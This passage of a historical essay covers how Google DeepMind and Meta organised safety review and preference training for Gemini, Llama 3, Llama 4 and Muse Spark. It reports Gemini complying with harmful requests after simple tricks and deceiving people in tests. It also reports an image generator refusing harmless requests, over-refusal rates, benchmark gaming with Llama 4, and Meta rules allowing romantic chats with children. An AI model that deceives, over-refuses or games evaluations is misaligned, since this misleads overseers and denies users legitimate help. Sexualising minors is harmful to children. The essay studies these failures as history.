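Google split the review of Gemini between Google DeepMind and the wider company. Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote impact assessments of the model's likely benefits and harms, and the laboratory's multidisciplinary Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed them. Google's AI Principles team separately assessed products such as Gemini Advanced before launch.

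The council also set targets for the model in areas such as child safety during the project, so reviewers on Gemini had some say before the model was finished. The known dispute among Bard's reviewers, by contrast, concerned a chatbot that was about to go public.

To keep some testing separate from training, Google had a group outside the development team run what it calls assurance evaluations, on prompts that the developers could not use. The group passed only general findings back to the developers. If the developers had known the prompts, they could have trained Gemini to pass the tests without making it any safer elsewhere. The drawback is that testers could tell the developers that medical advice was a weak area but could not show them exactly which answers had failed.

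Medical advice was in fact one of the weak areas, along with harassment. The 2024 edition describes several other problems:

- Early versions gave in to simple tricks and complied with requests that involved promoting violence, self-harm or dangerous substances.
- Testers found breaches of the content policies even when they used only mild attacks.
- Gemini sometimes guessed facts about people that a picture or video didn't show. Testers asked questions such as what level of education a person in a photograph had.
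- Gemini understood photographs less well when they came from poorer regions or from outside North America and Europe.

Standard tests of written stereotypes turned up much less. The laboratory measured bias with the score that Glaese and colleagues had used for Sparrow, and Gemini's average on one large test was close to 0. But the models answered nearly 99% of the questions correctly on most tests of this kind, so the tests could no longer reveal much. The laboratory wanted new ones that went beyond common stereotypes and two genders.

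Another set of tests covered abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Gemini could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with longer ones, and it sometimes managed to deceive or influence people in conversation. Experts thought it was unlikely to provide information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that would lead to a catastrophe. Toby Shevlane and Mary Phuong, who had co-written a 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, were core contributors to Gemini. Their presence suggests that safety researchers also worked on testing, although the contributor list doesn't show what each core contributor worked on.

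The red team and a small number of outside groups had at most ten weeks to test Ultra before launch, because they tested a version from December 2023 and Google launched Gemini Advanced on 8 February 2024. The outside groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently, but they did most of their testing with Google's safety filters on and had no access to the base model. Their results therefore show more about what an ordinary user would see than about what the model could do without its protections.

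Google also tested Gemini Advanced on its own staff, tens of thousands of whom tried it in the first 14 hours. In a more careful exercise, 164 trained testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations, about nine each. Testing this broad is better at finding common faults than faults that appear only with a particular kind of request.

### Sparrow's authors on the Gemini team

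Anil and colleagues list contributors by role, so it is possible to check how many of the people who made Sparrow went on to work on Gemini. Of the 34 names on the Sparrow paper, 22 reappear:

| Role on Gemini | Number | Authors of the Sparrow paper |
|---|---|---|
| Program lead | 2 | Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Lead, Human Data | 1 | Amelia Glaese |
| Core contributor | 10 | Martin Chadwick, Charlie Chen, Ramona Comanescu, Nicholas Fernando, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Maribeth Rauh, Phoebe Thacker, Maja Trebacz, Boxi Wu, Fan Yang |
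| Contributor | 9 | John Aslanides, Vlad Firoiu, Doug Fritz, Rory Greig, Geoffrey Irving, William Isaac, John Mellor, Jaume Sanchez Elias, Jonathan Uesato |

The count depends on how two names are matched. Fernando appears on the Gemini list as "Nick", and the list has two people called Fan Yang, but it isn't certain that either of them worked on Sparrow. The count excludes Susannah Young, another Sparrow author, who appears only in the acknowledgements.

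Glaese, McAleese, Trebacz and Aslanides share first authorship of the Sparrow paper. Of the four, only McAleese is missing from Gemini's contributor list. That alone doesn't show that he had left the company, since he could have been working on something else. Four of the six people who curated Sparrow's rules also worked on Gemini. The other two, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, aren't on the list, but Gemini's impact assessments drew on the catalogue of language-model risks that they had helped to write.

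This is good evidence of continuity. Manyika hadn't thanked DeepMind for its help with Bard, whereas Gemini had a large group of people who had already written rules for a chatbot, collected ratings and built reward models. The clearest case is Glaese, who as a lead was responsible throughout the project for a sub-team working on human data, which probably included collecting the ratings.

The match is much weaker evidence of authority. Core contributors had a "significant impact" on the project, but there are hundreds of them, listed in random order. They include Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and being on the same list doesn't mean that he and Trebacz had an equal say. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had plenty of authority, but they had been advisers on Sparrow, so their inclusion is little evidence of how much influence the researchers who did the work had.

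A few people had worked on both the reward models and the reinforcement learning for Sparrow, but the list names separate leads for Gemini's safety work (Jilin Chen), instruction tuning (Melvin Johnson) and reinforcement learning techniques (Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser). None of the four had co-written the Sparrow paper. Glaese could presumably influence what raters were asked, but the list doesn't show whether she could change the weight given to safety in the reward or object to a release.

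### The image generator

At the beginning of February 2024, Google let its chatbot generate images, including images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historical scenes in which Gemini had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War and the founding fathers of the United States as people of colour. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Fortune (2025) described the botched launch as the most notable of the bumps in Google's reorganization.

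Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who had written the instructions for improving Bard's answers, explained the failure on Google's blog the next day. The feature relied on Imagen 2, a separate image model. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. It had also tuned it to show a range of people, because Gemini had users all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want them to look different from each other.

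Raghavan said the tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive. He did not say how the tuning worked. Google could have trained the image model differently or changed users' requests before passing them on.

The original aim was reasonable. If an image generator draws almost every doctor as a white man, each picture may be acceptable on its own, and the bias shows only across many pictures. Glaese and colleagues had found the same problem in Sparrow's text. Google's safety guidelines for Gemini included providing content that "reflects our global user base".

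Encouraging variety in every picture is a crude way to correct such a bias. It works for "a doctor", where the user has left the person's appearance open, but fails for "a German soldier in 1943", which already largely specifies who should be in the picture. The correction needed a way to distinguish between these requests.

A test using requests such as "a doctor" or "a person walking a dog" would have shown the correction doing what Google wanted. Google could have exposed the fault by also testing requests for which variety was wrong, including historical scenes and requests that named a particular group. Meta had tested Llama 2-Chat in a similar way, with harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

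The published tests of the Gemini model could not have caught the problem. They covered text, image and video inputs but only text outputs, and the image generator, Imagen 2, was a separate model. Google may have tested the image generator in ways it didn't publish. If so, either the tests missed requests that ordinary users tried within three weeks, or the results did not stop the launch.

Google hasn't identified who designed the correction. Responsible-AI staff, image researchers or the app's own team could have done it, so the failure is poor evidence that any of these groups had too much or too little influence over Gemini. It does show that a fairness correction can introduce new errors, and that a product team needs to test for them as it would with any other change. Raghavan promised to improve the feature and test it extensively before pictures of people returned.

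## Safety staff moved closer to the models, November 2023 to December 2024

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the GenAI group, which trained its chatbots. In 2024 Google moved most of its AI Principles reviewers into Trust and Safety. Later that year it moved its responsible-AI researchers, and then the Gemini app team, into Google DeepMind. Executives at both companies argued that people work better close to the models. Staff who help train a model can change what it learns, but they may find it harder to oppose its release.

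### Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team

Meta confirmed on 18 November 2023 that it was splitting up its Responsible AI team. Most members would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, as Kaur (2023) reported in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*. A spokesperson said Meta wanted to bring them closer to "the development of core products and technologies". Those who joined generative AI would also keep supporting responsible-AI work elsewhere in the company.

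By then the team was much smaller. Meta had laid off some members earlier in the year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites a Business Insider report that an earlier restructuring had left a "shell of a team" with "little autonomy" and too much bureaucracy.

According to Benzinga's summary of Business Insider's reporting, the team had published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram. Some insiders wondered why that had taken so long. Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI organization until June 2022, said the team had begun to shift towards compliance that year under its technical engineering lead, Esteban Arcaute. Pesenti found the change "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

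These accounts are second-hand, and most of the critics in them are anonymous. If the accounts are right, Meta broke up a weak team that had spent at least part of its time on recommendation systems and legal requirements. The GenAI group had already trained Llama 2-Chat and its safety reward model, so the breakup took nobody away from preference training and may have added people to it. But Meta lost a team that could examine a product without being responsible for its success.

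Outside analysts offered TechTarget other explanations. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester linked the decision to Meta's "year of efficiency", its 2023 cost-cutting campaign. That fits the layoffs better than the transfers, since transferring people doesn't reduce the payroll. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI at Northeastern University, thought Meta might expect to need legal compliance more than in-house ethical advice once governments regulated AI. But according to Pesenti, the team had already turned to compliance, which would have been a reason to keep it.

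### Google divides its reviewers and researchers

Jen Gennai founded Google's responsible innovation group in 2018, after helping to write the AI Principles. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the group drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, who worked with product teams to check products against the principles.

In early 2024 Gennai left the group, and about 90% of its members moved to Trust and Safety, part of Google's global affairs division. Employees questioned whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. They had some reason to worry about losing a specialized group, though its separate status had not stopped Gennai from removing the recommendation to block Bard. Trust and Safety was outside the laboratory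 that trained Gemini, so the move did not put the reviewers under the people whose models they assessed.

On 18 April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) says the move was meant to improve their collaboration with the teams that design and build the models.

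Pichai was also moving the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google Research would focus on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. If the responsible-AI researchers had stayed there, they would have been studying models that Google DeepMind trained.

In his note, Pichai promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming, and said Google was investing in testing at Trust and Safety. Two months earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people after a fairness correction went wrong. Pichai didn't mention the incident, but he wrote that Google needed to be "best in class" at accurate and trustworthy products.

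The label "responsible AI" covered people with very different skills. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) describes one such team in January 2024 as designers, engineers and researchers who worked on how people use products. They could help write clearer instructions for raters or find out which refusals annoy users. Moving such a team into the laboratory gives it easier access to the people who train Gemini, but not control of a reward model.

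### The app team joins the laboratory

On 17 October 2024, Google moved the Gemini app team, still led by Sissie Hsiao, to Google DeepMind. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the change to improve feedback between the teams, get new models into the app faster and "make our post-training work proceed more efficiently". Prabhakar Raghavan, who had written the instructions for rewriting Bard's answers, moved from running search and advertising to become Google's chief technologist.

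Pichai's remark about post-training suggests that the app team took part in it, or at least that the laboratory had to coordinate it with the app team. If users complained that Gemini refused ordinary questions about medicines, the people who saw those complaints and the people who collected new comparisons would now both work for Demis Hassabis. That should make it easier to collect comparisons that address the complaints.

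Hassabis was now responsible for both the model and its main consumer product. Google had adopted an arrangement like Meta's, 20 months after Meta, but had put the product team inside a research laboratory. Pichai did not cite safety as a reason for the move, although it affected the team that decided much of what users would see.

### Google DeepMind's safety teams

Google DeepMind had meanwhile brought several of its safety teams together under Anca Dragan, in an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. Wiggers's *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment* introduced it with the example that Gemini, given the right prompt, would write deceptive content about the coming US presidential election. Besides such present-day problems, the organization also worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

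Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, set out how the work was divided in a summary first published in August 2024:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for the current Gemini models |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Training methods that allow for different values and viewpoints |
| AGI Alignment | Long-term research, such as understanding a model's internal workings and supervising models more capable than people |
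| Frontier Safety | Tests for dangerous abilities, and a company-wide framework for responding to them |

The last two formed the AGI Safety and Alignment team. Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team. Shane Legg was its executive sponsor, and by April 2025 he also led an AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, or about 90% in all. When a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked how big the team was, a member replied that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excludes people working on present-day safety, so it does not measure how many people worked on Gemini's behaviour.

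Another reader asked why the team did not put more effort into practical safety training and red teaming, since it had access to Google's models and computers. The reply was that other teams did most of that work. Gemini Safety, for example, ran a lot of automated red teaming. Google DeepMind seldom published papers on this work because much of it involved making existing techniques work in a real product.

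The long-term researchers contributed to some of this. Several of their projects aimed at methods that could be tested immediately, including activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. An intern with Gemini Safety was first author on a paper about making safety training more robust. But the team member who replied thought that most practical safety work had little to do with misalignment, the danger that a capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that doing only practical work might slow research on misalignment by a factor of about ten.

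### Research that was not ready for training

One long-term project, debate, dealt with answers that raters can't check. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could expose the other's errors.

Shah and colleagues tested debate with language models as judges, without training any of the models for the task. In some tests, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In theory, hearing the debate should be almost as good as having the information, but judges who heard the debate did significantly worse than judges who had the information. When the judge and the debaters had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Stronger debaters helped only a little.

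The researchers thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the judges were poor at assessing them. They planned to train better judges before training the debaters. Until that worked, Gemini's developers had little reason to replace ordinary ratings with debates, however close the two teams were.

The long-term researchers had also chosen not to work on current priorities for Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that such work took a lot of effort and had seemed a poor guide to future risks, though they later changed their minds. DeepMind's alignment researchers had trained Sparrow themselves, but two years later their successors left most such training to Gemini Safety and other teams.

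Frontier Safety, a small team, led Google's strategy for severe risks and wrote the Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of dangerous ability and is meant to connect each level to protective measures. The framework applied to every part of Google that used the most advanced models, so the team's rules gave researchers in the laboratory influence over products they did not run.

The framework did not bind the company. Shah and colleagues agreed with critics that it contained no commitments, and said this was because the science was at an early stage. They argued that whether Google did the work mattered more, and pointed to tests of Gemini 1.5 that they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk. Doing the tests is more useful than promising to do them. But a commitment would matter if a test went badly shortly before an important launch, which had not happened with Gemini 1.5.

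### How Llama 3 learned from preferences

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and one with 405 billion parameters in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes training with a single reward model for different abilities and no separate one for safety. In this respect, the procedure was simpler than Llama 2's.

The team repeated the procedure six times. In each round, raters compared answers from two versions of the chatbot and sometimes edited the better answer to improve it, which gave the reward model up to three answers to rank. The chatbot then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the team trained Llama 3 to imitate the one the reward model scored highest, along with other examples.

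The last step in each round was Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which adjusts the chatbot from pairs of answers without consulting a reward model. The error for each pair is

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

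This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each answer's score replaced by how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it. At the start nothing has changed, so both logarithms are 0 and the error is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer a hundred times as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the bracket comes to about 9.2. Multiplying by $\beta$, which Meta set at 0.1, gives 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72 and an error of 0.34.

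The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so training could reduce the error by lowering both, as long as the rejected answer's fell further. Meta added a second term to keep the chosen answer likely. The team also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it had used for Llama 2-Chat, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

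### Safety examples and borderline examples

Meta built safety into Llama 3 mainly through its training examples. Some prompts asked for help with something harmful, such as hacking voting machines to change an election result. Others, which the team called borderline, resembled harmful prompts but deserved a helpful answer. A chatbot that had learned to refuse any prompt containing the word "steal" would wrongly refuse one borderline test prompt, which asks how to steal the spotlight from a best friend who always acts like the main character.

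The team used both kinds of example in the imitation stage and again in DPO. In the DPO pairs, the chosen answer was the safe one for a harmful prompt and the helpful one for a borderline prompt, so that the chatbot learned not to refuse borderline prompts. It learned this distinction best from pairs whose two answers were very different.

The team adjusted the mix using the violation rate, which is how often the chatbot's answers break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests. It tracked both because a chatbot that refuses everything never breaks a policy but is useless. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. Where the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was hardest to learn, the team increased the proportion of borderline examples.

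Several of the findings would help someone writing safety data:

- Quality mattered more than quantity. Meta bought most of its examples from outside suppliers, whose workers made mistakes when a policy was subtle, and it built AI tools to help check them.
- The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. Larger models were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones.
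- Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so the team collected data for each one.
- Attackers can fill a long prompt with examples of a chatbot obeying harmful requests. Training on safe replies to such prompts largely stopped the attack, even with 256 examples, and hardly increased false refusals.

The team also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and edited old examples to match. Llama 2-Chat had sometimes lectured users, who may accept a short explanation more easily.

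Meta tested Llama 3's safety using its own prompts and policies. The largest model violated those policies much less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. When Meta added Llama Guard, a separate model that checks what users write and what the chatbot answers, the combination was at least as safe as two competing systems in each language tested. The team did not name the competitors and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the figures.

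### What Meta gave up with the safety reward

Llama 2-Chat's safety threshold of 0.15 expressed part of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness as a number, so anyone on the team could ask what would happen at 0.10 or 0.20. In Llama 3's training, the corresponding decision was how many harmful, borderline and ordinary examples to use.

DPO also has no term for how much harm an answer could do. If the chatbot's probabilities are the same for both pairs, a rejected answer that recommends mixing bleach with acid produces the same error as one that refuses to explain how to steal the spotlight. Raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer, but Meta used those marks to discard pairs with only a slight preference, and it had dropped the margin that gave clear preferences extra weight in Llama 2's reward model. To make the chatbot more careful about poisonous gas, the team would have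 to add more examples about it.

A reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen. DPO learns only from the pairs in its data, so those pairs need to resemble what the chatbot currently writes. Meta therefore used mainly the newest comparisons in each round.

Borderline preference pairs directly correct a flaw in Llama 2's reward rule, under which a bare refusal could score higher than a careful answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a much better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than Llama 2 had. It does not isolate the cause, and Llama 3 also had far more training text, larger models and new data, so the result isn't a fair comparison of DPO with a separate safety reward.

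Later research supports the emphasis on how people write the examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different kinds of safety answers. When the answers contained only a statement of refusal, the model answered 48% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming on one test after training on 256 examples, but only 24% after training on 1,024. When the answers contained only the reasons for concern, it answered 71% with either number of examples. Both kinds of training kept compliance with harmful requests at 6% or less. Adding more refusals to the training data can therefore make a chatbot much less useful and only slightly safer.

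False refusals also persisted. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives an example of a later Llama model, with about a billion parameters, declining a harmless request. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits Meta's finding that small models have more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Influence over training and the power to refuse

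One argument for embedding safety staff in the teams that build a product is that much of this work happens before anyone reviews a finished model. If a chatbot refuses questions about overdoses, a reviewer can report the problem, but someone on the training team can write the borderline examples that correct it. ITPro saw some sense in Meta's decision because embedded staff could point out potential harms during development. Kashyap Kompella, chief executive of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethics and engineering teams would both benefit from understanding each other's methods and constraints.

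Llama 3 shows that the people who choose training examples can do a lot for a model's safety. It is weaker evidence that moving the Responsible AI team into the GenAI group helped, because the group had already measured false refusals in Llama 2-Chat four months before those staff arrived. The Llama 3 paper credits the model's safety training to the Llama Team and doesn't attribute particular choices to the staff who moved.

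Google DeepMind's experience suggests that working close to a model does not by itself give safety researchers influence over its training. Its long-term alignment researchers worked in the same laboratory as Gemini's developers and knew a lot about human feedback, but they mostly did not work on Gemini's immediate problems. Gemini Safety influenced training because that was its job. A responsible-AI researcher who moved from Google Research would gain similar influence only with a similar assignment and managers willing to change the data when the researcher found a fault.

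The main argument against embedding safety staff is that someone who thinks a chatbot isn't ready may have to say so to a manager whose deadline depends on its release. Kompella therefore recommended a hybrid, with ethics staff taking part in development and a separate group overseeing risk, law and compliance. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, an analyst at Deep Analysis, doubted that companies would restrain themselves under any arrangement without strong outside enforcement.

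Safety staff at Google and Meta had little independent power to block a launch even before they were moved. Google had launched Bard against its own reviewers' advice, and Meta's team reportedly had little autonomy. But reviewers without that power could still put their objections on record. The dispute over Bard became public because two reviewers whose jobs did not depend on launching it had written that Google should wait.

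Google's arrangement after April 2024 was closer to Kompella's hybrid, with researchers in the laboratory and most of the former AI Principles reviewers in Trust and Safety. Its value would depend on whether Trust and Safety could delay a launch, which is unclear from Pichai's note. In its statement about its own reorganization, Meta described where the staff would go but mentioned no replacement for the central team.

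Companies can preserve independent testing more easily than an independent veto. For the first Gemini, a group outside the development team kept its test prompts hidden from the developers. Meta's team trained Llama 3 to do well on two measures and reported the results from its own private tests. The team may have carefully kept training and test prompts apart, but outsiders would have had more reason to trust the results if a separate group had run the tests.

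Embedded staff can still hold back a release, as Meta's GenAI group did with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the group released the largest and most capable version, so the delay did it little harm. Holding back a flagship model when a competitor was about to launch would have been harder.

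## Llama 4, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Meta's GenAI group lost its standing after it released Llama 4 in April 2025 and critics accused it of gaming benchmarks. Mark Zuckerberg gave the work to a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Between the two releases, a leaked rulebook showed who had approved the standards for what Meta's chatbots could say to children. In Meta's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused fewer dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones than Muse Spark did.

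### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors do the job that paid raters do in preference training. A developer that wants a high rating can tune a chatbot to write answers visitors like, much as it would tune one to score well on a reward model.

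Meta entered a special chat version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard after testing many other models there under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private Meta models on the overall leaderboard, with names such as "goose" and "kronus", and another 16 on a leaderboard for questions about images.

Part of the advantage of testing so many models is luck. Every rating has some random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. If a developer tests $n$ equally good models and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will on average be too high:

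$$\text{expected best rating} \approx \text{true rating} + c_n \times \text{typical error}$$

The number $c_n$ is 0 for a single model, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of 27 equally good models will seem about 20 points better than it is. On the site's chess-style scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes.

New votes would gradually correct that kind of error, but not an advantage that comes from style, because visitors really do like the chosen model best. Choosing among finished models by their ratings is much like the rejection sampling Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, with the public as the reward model. The count of 27 does not show how much Meta's models differed or how many were candidates for Llama 4.

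Visitors to a leaderboard have little reason to check facts, so a friendly, confident wrong answer can beat a correct one. They also have no reason to vote against an answer that would harm somebody else. A high rating is good evidence that people enjoy talking to a chatbot and weaker evidence that it is accurate or safe. The rating of a special version is even weaker evidence about the model developers can download.

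Critics also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. A Meta AI executive who has since left the company replied on X in April 2025 that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to Fortune (2026).

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is consistent with the executive's denial, because a team can use a chatty model for a ranking based on user preferences and another model for a mathematics test without training either on the test questions. But readers of the published scores would naturally assume that they all came from one model.

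LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and had long been unenthusiastic about language models. But The Decoder notes that the use of different models became known almost immediately after Llama 4's release, so the evidence for that doesn't depend on him.

### The end of the GenAI group

LeCun, the main source for what happened next inside Meta, told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

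In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that organizes workers to label data and rate answers for AI developers. Those ratings provide the human judgements that preference training needs. Fortune (2026) reports that Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. This put him in charge of Meta's chatbot models.

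The change also affected people who had worked on safety, including those who had come from the Responsible AI team in 2023. A product organization's failures could now affect them even if they had nothing to do with the benchmark scores. LeCun said many people had already left and others would follow, though he was not speaking of safety staff in particular.

### The rules for Meta's chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had the company's chief ethicist, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors were to use the standards when "building and training" generative AI products, so they applied to training as well as to the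 finished chatbots.

Under the standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards banned hate speech in general, but an exception let the chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. But it could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend".

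Some entries included a substitute for the answer the user wanted. If someone asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the image generator could instead show her holding an enormous fish. Such entries are easy to use in training because they supply both the answer to reject and the one to prefer.

Most of the entries only separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and Meta wrote in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Training therefore needs another way to rank the acceptable answers. For ordinary prompts, Llama 2-Chat's reward rule had used the helpfulness score. If Meta trained a chatbot under a similar rule, a romantic reply to a flirting teenager would carry no penalty, and training would favour it over a polite change of subject whenever raters found it more engaging. Reuters did not report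 how Meta turned the standards into ratings, so this effect is possible but not established.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

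A 200-page document may well contain mistakes, but several departments had approved this one. The people who approved it either accepted the passages about children or didn't check every example. If they didn't check every example, the chief ethicist's participation offered less protection than it seemed to.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford Law School scholar who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She pointed out that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. Meta had developed its content rules for users' posts, whereas a chatbot's words come from a model its maker trained.

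Business Insider later obtained an excerpt from the revised guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train Meta's chatbots. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and they bar anything that enables, encourages or endorses child sexual abuse. Chatbots may still discuss abuse as a subject, which matters because refusing to tell a child how to report abuse could do real harm.

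The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in the same period. It covered Google's parent company, Alphabet, as well as Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

### Objections from Meta's safety staff

Court documents published in January 2026 show that some of Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots two years earlier. New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, had obtained employees' emails and messages. This account comes from a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026).

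Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this. In February an employee reported that Zuckerberg also wanted to block it and to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers. The safety staff seem to have got much of what they wanted on these points.

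They were less successful with parental controls. In March 2024, two employees wrote in messages to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls and that staff were working on romantic chatbots open to users under 18. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the GenAI group's leaders had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted rules that were "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier" conversations.

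The objections reached Meta's senior leadership. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of AI companions, and asked whether the company wanted its products to be known for that.

Meta called the filing "cherry-picking". Stone argued that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots for younger users. The filing cites no messages or memos that Zuckerberg wrote, so its account of his views relies on other employees' summaries, chosen by a party to the lawsuit. The documents are better evidence that safety staff objected, because those staff wrote their objections down.

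This dispute was about product rules and features, such as who could use a romantic chatbot and whether parents could turn it off. Building a reward model could not have provided parental controls. A safety team inside the GenAI group might have made the chatbots flirt less, but the decisions these employees contested were up to the group's leaders and Zuckerberg.

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified in the case as an expert for the state, also cited Meta's internal tests, in which chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The tests show that Meta could find such failures before a launch. The figure does not measure what children encountered, because Meta had not released the product tested.

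### How Meta trained Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its general index, compared with 18 for the better of the two Llama 4 models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

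Muse Spark was also Meta's first AI model without openly available weights (parameters), so users can't train the safety out of it, as anyone who downloaded a Llama model could. Meta assumed in its risk assessment that users have no access to the weights. Wang has said that Meta plans to make future versions open, which would require a different assessment.

Some of Muse Spark's training did not depend on preferences at all. Meta wrote that its reinforcement learning "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time", according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026). In its simplest form, such a reward would be

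$$R = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{thinking time}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developers choose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and every thousand words of thinking costs 0.02. A correct answer after 2,000 words of thinking earns 0.96, and the same answer after 10,000 words earns 0.80. Both beat a quick wrong answer, however pleasant it sounds.

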